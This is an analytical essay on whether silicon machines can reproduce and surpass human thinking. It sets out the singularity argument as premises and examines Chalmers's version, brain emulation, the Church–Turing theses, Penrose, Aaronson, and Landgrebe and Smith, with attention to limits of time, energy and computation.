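# Can silicon reproduce and surpass human thinking? The singularity argument and its resource limits

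## The argument that silicon can match and then surpass the brain

Singularitarians are writers who expect machines to exceed human intelligence and abruptly change the world. They start from the claim that the brain is a physical object governed by physical laws, and conclude that silicon machines will redesign themselves until they far surpass human thought. Their argument also relies on several claims about computers, some about what is possible in principle and others about what is feasible with limited resources. The critics most relevant here accept much of the first group but doubt the second, because a real mind has to run at a certain speed, on a certain amount of energy, with a program that somebody can find.

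In this dispute, thinking means performing tasks such as solving a problem, following a conversation or designing a bridge. A silicon brain is any silicon-based machine that reproduces human thinking in that sense, whether or not it copies the brain's structure. Whether it would also be conscious, meaning that it would feel like something to be the machine, is a separate question. That question matters here only where an argument depends on it.

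### Programs, universal machines and simulations

A program is a finite list of instructions that determines which elementary steps a computer takes, on which stored numbers, and in what order. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program another computer can run, given enough time and memory. The mathematician Alan Turing worked out the idea in 1936. An ordinary laptop is universal except that its memory is finite. Mathematicians can ignore limits on time and memory when they only want to know what is computable, but those limits could matter a great deal to an engineer.

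A simulation is a program whose stored numbers represent the state of another system and change as that system changes. A simple simulation of a brain would store a voltage for every neuron (nerve cell) and a strength for every synapse (the junction between two neurons). It would use these to compute each voltage a fraction of a millisecond later, overwrite the old values, and repeat. Finer detail and shorter time steps both require more arithmetic for each second of brain activity.

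Engineers usually count that arithmetic in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored with a fixed number of digits and a movable point. The slowdown factor is the number of seconds of computing needed per second of brain activity, so a factor of 1 means the simulation runs in real time. Suppose, using invented figures, that one second of brain activity takes 10<sup>18</sup> operations to simulate and the computer runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. The slowdown factor is then 1,000, and simulating a minute of thought takes nearly 17 hours.

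### What "singularity" has meant

Authors have used the word "singularity" to mean different things. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. The remark was about the pace of change, not intelligent machines in particular.

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed a mechanism for surpassing the brain in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it would design better machines than people can, those machines would design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine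 before 2000, probably out of vast artificial neural circuitry.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean a point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and the old models of human affairs stop working. He reasoned largely from the steady improvement of computer hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

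The inventor Ray Kurzweil emphasizes rates of change. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. In his account, growth rates stay finite and only look vertical to people without enhanced minds. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he describes the Singularity more specifically as people merging with AI around 2045, through links between the brain and artificial neurons in the cloud. He calls the word a metaphor for a change too radical for present minds to comprehend.

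The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sorted these uses into a loose sense (rapid change with unpredictable results), a very strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity) and a moderate one (Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed or intelligence becomes infinite). A singularity in the strict sense is probably impossible. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines a singularity as infinite change in finite time and concedes that the laws of physics will likely prevent one. He adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that approaching them would still transform the world.

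Different versions of the argument are open to different objections. Vinge and Kurzweil both base their dates on hardware trends, so a stall in hardware directly weakens their arguments. Good's argument does not rely on a trend. It depends on better designers producing better designers, so a critic of Good has to show where that loop weakens.

### The argument in five premises

Without the dates, the singularitarian case comes down to this:

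1. The brain is a physical machine.
2. A universal machine can simulate it.
3. Somebody can afford to run the simulation at a useful speed.
4. Engineers can then make the silicon faster and larger, so that it outperforms the brain.
5. The resulting machine improves its own design, and its successors do the same.

The first two premises concern whether silicon thought is possible in principle, the third concerns whether we have the resources to build it, and the last two extend the argument beyond human level to runaway growth. People who argue about "the singularity" often mix up these questions. An argument that silicon can think does not establish when it will, or that runaway growth will follow.

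Turing stated the argument's opening step in a 1951 radio address, which Aaronson (2013) quotes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. He said that if real brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed digital computer will behave like a brain. He warned that this inference also assumes that calculation can in principle predict what this sort of machine does, which could reasonably be challenged. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had denied this assumption on quantum-mechanical grounds. Hutter adopts it in the form of the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a universal machine can simulate any physical process.

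Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who is not a singularitarian, thinks the doubters bear the burden of proof about what physics could ultimately allow. On that question, he calls the singularitarians "the scientific conservatives" and those who dismiss their vision as fantasy the radicals, because he thinks the singularitarians are only following orthodox physics and brain science to their conclusions. If the brain is a computer made of flesh, he sees no reason to think that copying its program onto another material will always be impossible. He wants anyone who calls this a fantasy to name the feature of the physical universe that makes it one. That demand is fair, but it covers only premises 1 and 2, and Aaronson concedes that the singularitarians' timescales might be wildly off.

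Even singularitarians have hesitated over premise 3. In one of the movement's founding texts, Vinge raises a resource objection to his own thesis. He describes a 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, held by the supercomputer firm Thinking Machines Corporation. The participants broadly agreed that minds can exist in non-biological materials, but they disagreed about the raw computing power of a brain. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If that second group was right, Vinge wrote, "we might never see a Singularity". Hardware would grow very powerful and then level off, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

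Vinge also considered running a human-equivalent mind slowly on weak hardware. He called this far-fetched, though not incoherent. A universal machine with enough memory guarantees that something like it is possible. Whether such a mind matches a human one depends on what it is for, since it might need a working day to do a minute's worth of human thinking.

Electronic parts switch much faster than neurons, so premise 4 looks like the easy one. Good expected the machine's pulse rate to be perhaps a million times higher than the brain's, but concluded that it would probably still need to be "ultraparallel", doing a great many things at once (quoted on the website organism.earth). Speed is also only one way of being better. Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs fast, from a strong kind that goes beyond speed, and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's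 thinking would add up to any human insight. Faster and larger chips provide the weak kind fairly directly, but the strong kind also requires someone to discover what to do with the extra capacity.

On premise 5, Kurzweil wrote in a question-and-answer text for *The Singularity Is Near* that non-biological intelligence "will have access to its own design" and will improve itself in ever faster cycles. Access to a design does not guarantee the ability to improve it, and each cycle also needs time and a supply of materials.

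The resource objections fall on different premises, and they leave different amounts of the argument standing.

| Objection | Premise in dispute | What survives if the objection is right |
|---|---|---|
| Universality assumes unlimited time and memory | The step from 2 to 3 | Silicon thought in principle, with no assurance that anyone can run it |
| Neurons do far more computing than simple models assume | 3 | Silicon thought once hardware is much cheaper, if ever |
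| The simulation cannot keep up with events | 3 | A mind that gets the right answers late |
| Silicon needs too much energy for the same work | 3 and 4 | A few costly silicon brains, with little room to enlarge them |
| Nobody can find the right program in reasonable time | 3, for machines that do not copy a brain | Copying a brain |
| Heat, distance and component size limit chips | 4 | Machines near human level |
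| Each round of improvement costs more or gains less | 5 | Superhuman machines without an explosion |

None of these touches premises 1 and 2. A critic can accept all of the singularitarians' physics and still expect no singularity.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form, and did so in order to force opponents to say which step they reject. It uses three grades of machine. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

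1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" covers the combined wait. These timescales are deliberately much looser than most singularitarian forecasts. In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and considered software a bigger bottleneck than hardware.

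For the first step, Chalmers relies mainly on what he calls the emulation argument. He argues that the human brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that if they do, there will be AI. He concludes that there will be AI before long unless something prevents it. By emulation he means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour. He also measures intelligence by behaviour. This sets aside the view of the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block that a perfect imitation might still lack understanding or consciousness, but machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

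The argument depends mainly on the claim about capacity. Chalmers supports it by saying that one can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and can emulate any machine by simulating its microphysics. That establishes possibility in principle, premise 2 of the five. But to have the capacity "before long", people must also have the resources to use it, and simulating a brain atom by atom would take more resources than any other method. Chalmers also cites the general progress of science, which has so far shown no limit in this area. When the theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex to emulate in time, Chalmers, in a reply also titled *The Singularity*, allowed a century for simulating individual cells and their connections very well, another for the remaining structure in neurons and the overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings.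 Chalmers admits that these "seat-of-the-pants" figures are not science. They are guesses about how fast knowledge will grow, and they don't include estimates of the computation or power required.

The physicist Roger Penrose, among others, doubts that the brain is computable. He holds that it uses non-algorithmic quantum processes. Chalmers replies that if nature contains such processes, engineers could build artificial systems that use them. This reply supports the possibility of artificial intelligence, but not obviously that of silicon brains in the singularitarian sense, because a machine that used such processes would no longer be a universal computer running a program.

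The step from AI to AI+ depends on the method that produced the AI being "extendible", meaning easy to improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. For the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into an induction. The first AI+ system is more intelligent than its creator by some amount δ. If every system can and does create a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, enough generations will reach superintelligence. The crucial assumption is what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain instead led to a 5% gain, then to 2.5%, and so on by halves, the gains would never stop, but together they would raise intelligence only about 21% above its starting level. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural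 obstacle, but finds proportionality plausible because small differences between human designers seem to make large differences to what they design.

### Resource limits and the "absent defeaters" clause

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A critic of Chalmers's 2009 talk presenting the argument, writing on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), took this condition to exclude anything that might get in the way. On that reading the argument establishes very little, since nearly any forecast comes true if nothing gets in its way.

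The 2010 paper defines a defeater more narrowly, as anything that prevents intelligent systems from manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems. Chalmers points out that not everything that would prevent a singularity counts as a defeater. Some defeaters are motivational, as when people decide against building such machines or forbid it. Others are situational, such as disasters and resource limitations. Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of something like energy, and that this one might too. Chalmers expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, which would then find more, but doesn't estimate how much energy a generation would use.

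Chalmers says in a footnote that the line between a defeater and a false premise is blurry. Some circumstances stop people from using a capacity they have, others show that they never had it, and resource limitations could do either. Chalmers thinks this will not matter much for the paper's purposes, but it matters a lot for the resource objections. If emulating one brain took more electricity than the world generates, that could count as a defeater, and Chalmers's argument could be sound even if no superintelligence ever appeared. It could also mean that people lack the capacity to emulate brains, in which case the emulation argument would fail at its second step. A permanent and enormous resource requirement seems more naturally described as a lack of capacity, and a temporary shortage of chips or money as a defeater. Treating every resource limit as a defeater protects the argument from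 these objections but removes most of its value as a forecast.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

An influential thought experiment supports the possibility of silicon thought by imagining a brain gradually replaced with artificial parts. In the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain, layer by layer, with a computer simulation. In Chalmers's version, a tiny device monitors one neuron until it can simulate the neuron's behaviour well enough to take its place, perhaps communicating by radio with a computer outside the skull that does the processing. The process is repeated until no biological neurons remain. Each new part interacts with its neighbours just as the old one did, so the person goes on talking and reasoning as before, even when the system is wholly artificial.

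Chalmers uses the story to argue that consciousness depends on a system's organisation. During the replacement, consciousness would have to vanish suddenly when a single tiny part was replaced, fade while the person noticed nothing and behaved as before, or stay. Chalmers finds the first two very hard to believe. An argument about performance alone doesn't need to settle what happens to consciousness. If the outputs never change, then thinking, measured by performance, hasn't changed either, and it depends on how the parts work together rather than what they are made of. Philosophers call this view substrate independence.

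But the story assumes that suitable replacement parts can exist. Chalmers stipulates that each element perfectly duplicates the input and output behaviour of the original, and he acknowledges that the existence of such elements is "a substantive claim". Aaronson asks how anyone would decide that a microchip was functionally equivalent to a neuron. One would have to know which inputs to test, for how long, and which of the cell's slow chemical changes count.

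The assumption also covers timing. An artificial neuron must respond as quickly as the cell it replaces, because the biological neurons around it keep to their own schedule. A simulation of a whole brain and its surroundings can run a thousand times too slowly and stay in step, but in a partly replaced brain every artificial part must match the speed of the biological neurons from the first day. Size is also a constraint. Either the part must fit where the neuron was, with its power supply and without overheating the surrounding tissue, or the radio link must carry the traffic of the replaced cells, and eventually of every neuron, with almost no delay. Brains tolerate noise and the death of individual neurons, so a defender can reply that the copies need not be perfect. That tolerance helps with random errors, but a delay common to all the parts would not average out.

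Gradual replacement is therefore a good argument that the material makes no difference if the parts perform alike. But it gives no independent reason to believe that silicon parts of the right speed and size can exist, so premise 3 needs other support.

### Copying a brain or designing a mind

Singularitarians have two main routes to a silicon brain, and a cost estimate for one can be irrelevant to the other.

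The first is whole brain emulation, a computer model that copies a brain's structure in enough detail to behave as that brain would. In one proposal, technicians freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the result into a model of how neurons behave. This doesn't require a theory of how thought works. Chalmers expects that brute-force emulation could come before such a theory, which researchers would then work out by experimenting on the copy. However, the copy reproduces everything in the model, including detail that may not contribute to thinking, and all of it uses computing resources. Chalmers also notes that, past a certain point, emulating a brain better does not produce a more intelligent system, so reaching AI+ requires faster hardware, changes to the copy, or another method.

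Aaronson distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating some brain-like entity that could pass Turing's test of conversation. The quantum limits on copying that Aaronson explores would threaten the first, and with it the hope of moving one's own mind into a computer. They would not stop anyone from building a silicon brain that doesn't copy a particular person's.

The other route is to design intelligence from scratch, by writing the program directly, by training a learning system, or by evolving programs through variation and selection. Such a machine need not imitate cells, so it might use a small fraction of the resources an emulation needs, or more if the brain turns out to be an unusually efficient design. Chalmers considers these methods extendible, since programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. In 2010 he thought direct programming was the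 least promising of them. In Kurzweil's merger of brains with machines, people keep the biological mind and add artificial layers to it.

The designers lack a blueprint. Evolution shows that an unguided process can produce human intelligence, and Chalmers at first offered this as a second argument for AI. After the commentaries on his paper, he gave it a secondary role. The evolution of the brain took hundreds of millions of years and involved far more complexity than the brain itself. It may also have depended on great luck, and our existence doesn't rule this out, because only where evolution succeeded is there anyone to consider the question. Human designers have foresight, which evolution lacked, but they still have to search for a design that works. Vinge expected the software to come only after many false starts, and therefore only once hardware was substantially more powerful than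 a brain. The resources needed to reach the first thinking machine this way include those used on the failed attempts.

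## Universal computation and the simulation of brains

Singularitarians often cite Turing to support premise 2, that a universal machine can simulate the brain. He proved something narrower in 1936. Others have since attached his name to broader claims about physics and computational resources, and one can accept some of these claims while doubting the rest.

### One theorem and three theses

A Turing machine is an idealized device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape divided into squares. For each symbol it might read and each internal state it might be in, a finite table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Turing showed that one such machine can simulate any other. He wrote out a machine's table as a string of symbols, put that string on the tape of a second machine, and designed the second machine to look up each step and carry it out. The part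 of his paper reproduced in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* opens with the claim that there is "a single machine which can be used to compute any computable sequence". This is a theorem, but "computable" here means computable by a Turing machine. Turing also proved that no Turing machine can decide, for every formula of a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable.

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person following a fixed procedure can compute. According to Jack Copeland's *The Church-Turing Thesis* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a procedure has finitely many exact instructions, finishes in finitely many steps, can be carried out by a person with pencil and paper, and demands no insight or ingenuity. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did this for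 a living. Turing argued for the thesis from that person's limits, such as being able to tell only finitely many symbols apart, but he regarded every argument for it as ultimately an appeal to intuition. Some logicians, including Saul Kripke, have since argued that a proof is possible. Hardly anyone doubts the thesis, partly because every other attempt to define such procedures exactly has arrived at the same set of computable functions. But the thesis is only about what a person can compute by following instructions, so it doesn't cover a brain recognizing a face.

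The physical Church–Turing thesis does cover it. The physicist David Deutsch proposed an influential version in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). It requires that a universal machine be able to simulate "perfectly" any physical system on which one could experiment, so that no measurement of the outputs would reveal a statistical difference. An ordinary Turing machine can't do this for the systems of classical physics, though it can approximate them as closely as one likes. Their quantities vary continuously, so there are too many possible states for each to have its own finite description on a tape. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, whose memory elements can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and showed that it can perfectly simulate any physical system with a finite-dimensional state space (roughly, a finite number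 of distinguishable states). This computer can't compute any function from whole numbers to whole numbers that a Turing machine can't.

Deutsch wrote that whether everything in nature meets that condition "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better, but he gave a reason to expect that it does. If the theory of black-hole thermodynamics is right, a region with a surface of a given area has only finitely many distinguishable states. For a sphere 20 centimetres across, large enough to hold a brain, his formula gives a limit of roughly 10<sup>68</sup> bits, which is more memory than anyone will ever build.

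The extended Church–Turing thesis adds that such a simulation needs at most polynomially more steps than the process itself. A polynomial number of steps grows like a fixed power of the size of the task, n, for example n<sup>3</sup>, while an exponential number grows like 2<sup>n</sup>. When n is 100, n<sup>3</sup> is a million and 2<sup>n</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>.

Quantum computers are the standard challenge to the extended thesis. To track n interacting two-state particles exactly, an ordinary computer using the direct method must store 2<sup>n</sup> numbers. For 300 particles, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, whereas a quantum computer needs only about 300 memory elements. Most experts expect that ordinary computers have no much more efficient method, though nobody has proved this. A quantum version of the thesis may be true, and Aaronson writes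 that, as far as anyone knows, a quantum Turing machine could efficiently simulate our universe.

This challenge matters less for brains than one might expect. Aaronson doubts that the brain is a quantum computer in any interesting sense. When he wrote, entangled states, in which particles share a single quantum state, generally lasted a few seconds at most in laboratories near absolute zero, and brains are warm and wet. Quantum computers are also good at tasks like factoring large integers, which are unlike the tasks people do well. If the brain's computing is classical, an ordinary computer can simulate it without an exponential slowdown.

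| Claim | Standing | What it adds about brains |
|---|---|---|
| One Turing machine can run any other | Theorem | Nothing, until someone shows that a Turing machine can do what a brain does |
| Church–Turing thesis | Widely accepted; most logicians think it cannot be proved | Covers a person calculating by rote |
| Physical Church–Turing thesis | Conjecture about nature, consistent with known physics | Supports premise 2 |
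| Extended Church–Turing thesis | Doubtful for ordinary computers | Would rule out exponential cost, but a polynomial cost can still be enormous |

### What "given enough time and memory" leaves out

These four claims hold regardless of how much time, energy or money a computation takes. They would still be true if every computer became a trillion times slower, even though nobody could then simulate anything of interest.

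Even if the brain is a physical system and a universal machine can simulate any physical system, a laptop can simulate a brain only if it has enough memory and time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, modern computers can compute anything an algorithm can "for as long as they have time and memory", so a laptop is a universal machine only within those limits. A laptop that can't hold a description of the brain's state can't start the simulation. With an endless supply of disks it could store the description, but it might still take billions of years to simulate the first second.

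Universality therefore supports premise 2 but has no bearing on premise 3, that somebody has the resources to run the simulation at a useful speed. Computers keep getting bigger and faster, but a singularitarian who cites this in support of premise 3 is forecasting that the growth will continue, and that forecast needs separate evidence.

### Overhead and the level of detail

Simulation overhead is how much more work a computer does to imitate a system than the system does itself. When one computer imitates another, the overhead can be small. Aaronson mentions a result from complexity theory that a program taking about n<sup>2.0001</sup> steps can run any program that takes n<sup>2</sup> steps. He infers that predicting another agent takes only slightly more computing power than that agent has.

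But this assumes that the agent is already a program. A brain is tissue, and the modeller must decide which of its parts to represent. The number of operations needed to simulate one second of brain activity is then roughly the number of parts, times the number of updates each part needs per second, times the number of operations in one update. The parts of a brain all change at once, but a computer with fewer processors than the model has parts must update them in turn.

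Suppose we simulate a brain particle by particle. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) puts the number of particles at roughly 10<sup>26</sup>. Chemists who simulate moving atoms typically use time steps of about a femtosecond, or 10<sup>-15</sup> seconds, so one second of brain activity would take about 10<sup>41</sup> updates. Even if each update took a single operation, a computer running at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s would need around three million billion years, more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. This estimate treats the particles as classical objects. In an exact quantum simulation on an ordinary computer, the list of numbers needed to describe the system would double with each added two-state particle.

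A model of the brain's chemistry could need far less computation than the particle model by storing the concentration of each substance in each small compartment of a cell and ignoring individual molecules. A model of neurons needs even less. About 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each updated ten thousand times a second, require only 10<sup>15</sup> updates per second, fewer than the particle model by a factor of 10<sup>26</sup>. Synapses and more realistic cells would raise the total considerably, but no plausible correction would raise it by anything close to that factor.

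The argument for simulating a brain also depends on the level of detail simulated. The physical thesis gives the best assurance for a simulation that starts from the particles, because the laws of physics apply most directly there, but nobody could supply the computing power to run it. A neuron model might be feasible, but neither Turing nor Deutsch gives any reason to think that it would behave like a brain. It would do so only if the details it leaves out make no difference to thought, which is a question for neuroscience. Singularitarians who cite universality to show that simulation is possible, and then use neuron counts to estimate the computing power required, are talking about two different simulations.

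### Does the Church–Turing thesis apply to all machines?

Copeland thinks that many philosophers of mind have misread Turing. He quotes Daniel Dennett's claim that Turing proved his universal machine can compute any function that a computer of any design can. He also quotes Paul and Patricia Churchland's claim that Turing's results entail that a standard computer, given the right program, memory and time, can compute any rule-governed function. Turing proved neither claim. His theorem concerns only Turing machines, and his thesis concerns people calculating by rote, but a machine of another kind might have a basic operation that no person with a pencil could perform.

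Copeland describes a hypothetical accelerating Turing machine, which does its first step in one moment, its second in half a moment, its third in a quarter, and so on, so that it completes infinitely many steps within two moments. It could tell whether any given program ever stops, which no ordinary Turing machine can do for every program. The example refutes the claim that no conceivable machine could compute more than a Turing machine can. Copeland considers it an open question whether the actual laws of physics allow any machine to do so. He also objects to the name "physical Church–Turing thesis", since neither Church nor Turing proposed such a thesis.

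Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, separates the claims in a similar way. The original arguments support a mathematical thesis, and the physical thesis needs its own defence, which he offers for a modest version. The mistake is easy to make. The blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* describes its author's astonishment at finding the mistake in a new encyclopedia of the philosophy of science, in an entry under the author's own name. The printed entry said that if Turing's thesis is correct, computers "can reproduce mental processes".

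Copeland and Piccinini are right about this, and citing Turing's theorem alone does not defend premise 2. The premise has to rest instead on the fact that the known laws of physics appear to be computable, which is good but not conclusive support. However, the charge of misreading gives no reason to think that the brain does anything a Turing machine cannot.

### Continuous information and noise

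Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a related complaint in the FUTURES Podcast's *Coevolution of Humans and Machines w/ Edward A. Lee*. His colleagues, he says, learn about the universal Turing machine and "misinterpret" it as a universal machine. Turing machines proceed in discrete steps, work on digital data, and eventually stop. Of these three properties, Lee thinks people have only the last. He is willing to grant that the brain is a machine and that the mind is information, but he sees no good reason to think that the information is digital. (He also objects that treating neurons as logic gates ignores the timing of their firing.)

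Lee supports this with a theorem of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. A noisy communication channel can carry only a finite number of bits in a given time, and every real channel has noise. Uploading a mind therefore requires assuming that a finite number of bits can represent it. Lee says that no experiment could falsify this assumption, so it is a faith rather than a scientific hypothesis. He adds that nobody, except perhaps the person uploaded, could know whether an upload had worked.

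But neurons communicate through noisy channels too. If noise limits what a scanner can read from a cell, it also limits what neighbouring cells can pick up from it. A voltage may have infinitely many decimal places, but those far below the noise cannot carry a usable signal from one neuron to the next. If the brain amplifies tiny fluctuations, they can still affect the outcome by chance. A simulation can supply fluctuations with the same statistics. It will then behave differently from the original brain at particular moments, but it need not think any worse.

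Deutsch's work is relevant to both parts of Lee's argument. Ordinary computers have long approximated continuous systems as accurately as their users need, and if a bounded region has only finitely many distinguishable states, it doesn't contain infinite information. On testability, Deutsch observes that general principles such as the conservation of energy are not directly falsifiable either, and that physicists judge them through the specific theories that obey or violate them. The rival hypothesis, that a mind contains infinite information, is no easier to test with noisy instruments.

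Turing conceded in 1950, in a passage Aaronson quotes, that a discrete machine must differ from a continuous one, but he said that an interrogator in his conversation test could not take advantage of the difference. Lee's argument is a much bigger problem for someone who wants to survive as an upload than for someone who wants a machine that thinks.

### Penrose and non-computable physics

Penrose goes further than Lee and argues that the brain does something no Turing machine could even approximate. He starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any machine M that outputs only true mathematical statements, one can use its program to construct a statement that amounts to "M will never output this statement". M can't output it, because doing so would make it false, but we can see from outside M that it is true. Penrose concludes that human mathematicians can do something no such machine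 can, and so their brains are not running an algorithm.

Aaronson, summarizing the standard replies, notes that the argument requires M to be infallible, which no human mathematician is. To see that the statement is true, we would also have to know that M never errs, and it is unclear how anyone could. The same kind of argument applies to people, since Penrose can't consistently affirm "Penrose will never affirm this statement", though an AI program easily could.

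Penrose looks for the missing ingredient in quantum gravity. He conjectures that it involves processes that no Turing machine can simulate, and that microtubules, structural fibres inside cells, make neurons sensitive to these processes. Microtubules occur in other cells too, and Aaronson reports no clear evidence that they respond to such effects. The best support Penrose could offer for uncomputable physics was a theorem that no algorithm can decide whether two four-dimensional shapes are equivalent, and a speculation that quantum gravity might involve sums over such shapes. By contrast, a computer can simulate all the physical laws discovered over the centuries, given the starting conditions. Penrose could still be right, because there is no settled theory of quantum gravity. But premise 2 would fail only if physics contained uncomputable processes and thinking depended on them, and there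 is little evidence for either.

### Can anyone copy the state of a brain?

Aaronson's own doubt is about the starting conditions. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out any procedure for copying an arbitrary unknown quantum state. A single quantum bit is a combination of 0 and 1 with weights α and β. Copying it would produce terms such as α<sup>2</sup> and αβ, but quantum evolution is linear and cannot multiply the weights together. Measuring the bit yields one yes-or-no answer and destroys the rest of the information.

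This could matter for brains if they amplify microscopic events. Aaronson suggests that fluctuations in the sodium channels of neurons might grow chaotically until they affect a decision, perhaps within 30 seconds. If so, a scanner could not record everything that influences a person's next action without disturbing the brain. He presents this as a possibility for physicists and neuroscientists to investigate, and is sceptical of the larger theory of freedom he builds on it. He looks for an obstacle in the laws of physics because singularitarians can answer any practical difficulty by proposing a future technology, such as a swarm of scanning nanorobots.

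Aaronson accepts that, even if his speculation is right, ordinary, non-invasive measurements might be enough to build a digital "mockup" of a person that could fool the person's closest friends and relatives for decades. The mockup would still pass Turing's test, though its responses might eventually diverge badly from the original's.

### Landgrebe and Smith on missing models

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think that machines will never match general human intelligence, although they accept that the mind is wholly physical. A computer needs a mathematical model of whatever it reproduces, and they argue that nobody will ever obtain an adequate one for a system as complex as a human being. Their case does not depend on limited resources: "The argument is not a claim about computational speed or hardware".

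They set out their opponents' argument from Deutsch in three steps:

1. The human brain is a finitely realizable physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, a closed system evolves according to U(t) = e<sup>−iHt/ħ</sup>, where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy and interactions and ħ is a constant of nature.
3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this evolution to any precision, so nothing prevents it in principle.

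Landgrebe and Smith object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture that modern physics does not support, because physicists have good models only of artificial or idealized situations. Deutsch agreed that the question is open. But the lack of a convenient model for turbulent water, for example, doesn't show that its behavior is uncomputable, and Landgrebe and Smith don't claim that it is.

Their main objection is that the argument starts from a known H and a known initial state. For a brain, this would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information. Nobody has such a model or could make the measurements. They say that the dynamics may well be computable once known, but that we will never know them.

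They also argue that a perfect simulation of one brain would not help, because it would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system. In an ergodic system, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases. Their example of a non-ergodic system is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chance. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round, because one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9. They argue that past data are no guide to the future in non-ergodic systems, and that people and their environments are both non-ergodic.

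This last reply fails against a simulated brain, even if it works against machines that learn from data. A real brain also follows a single trajectory, and it can handle non-ergodic processes. Landgrebe and Smith themselves define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to such processes without preparation. A perfect simulation of a brain, connected to senses and a body, would respond as the brain does, without needing to forecast the world any better than a person can.

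### Is the exact state a fair demand?

Requiring 10<sup>26</sup> particle states is reasonable if the goal is to predict what one particular person will do. But a silicon brain only has to think as well as some normal person, and many different arrangements of particles meet that standard. No two human brains are the same, and the particles in each are rearranged every instant. Drinking a glass of water changes an astronomical number of them without affecting the person's ability to do arithmetic.

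Landgrebe and Smith would answer that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system, and they point out that drugs and disease disrupt it. Those cases show that some details matter, but a drug shifts the chemistry of many cells in the same direction, whereas heat constantly moves individual molecules at random. They also argued in their book that any approximation of a complex system will drift exponentially away from the real one. That is a serious problem for forecasting, but a simulated person who chooses tea when the original would have chosen coffee is still thinking.

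What a person knows and can do depends on the particular connections between their neurons, so one can't make a brain by scattering typical neurons at random and connecting them in typical proportions. The builder must measure those connections well enough, or grow or train a new set, and must also know which properties of each cell to include. This requires far less information than the state of every particle, but nobody has yet managed it for a human brain.

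*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) reviews Landgrebe and Smith's book and discusses the standard a machine should have to meet. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, distinguishes producing the same outputs as a person by any means from also going through the same internal steps. He thinks most AI research aims only at the former. In his view, human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within it. People also get by with incomplete models of the world, despite making mistakes. Rapaport argues that all models leave things out, and that a mind that left nothing out would be too overwhelmed to act.

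Rapaport also separates two meanings of "cannot". Landgrebe and Smith may have shown that no currently known mathematics can fully model a complex system. They also assert that no future mathematics could, and compare this with the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops, but they give no such proof. They rely partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He adds that engineers build steam engines and computers without perfect models of them, though both are complex systems by Landgrebe and Smith's own account.

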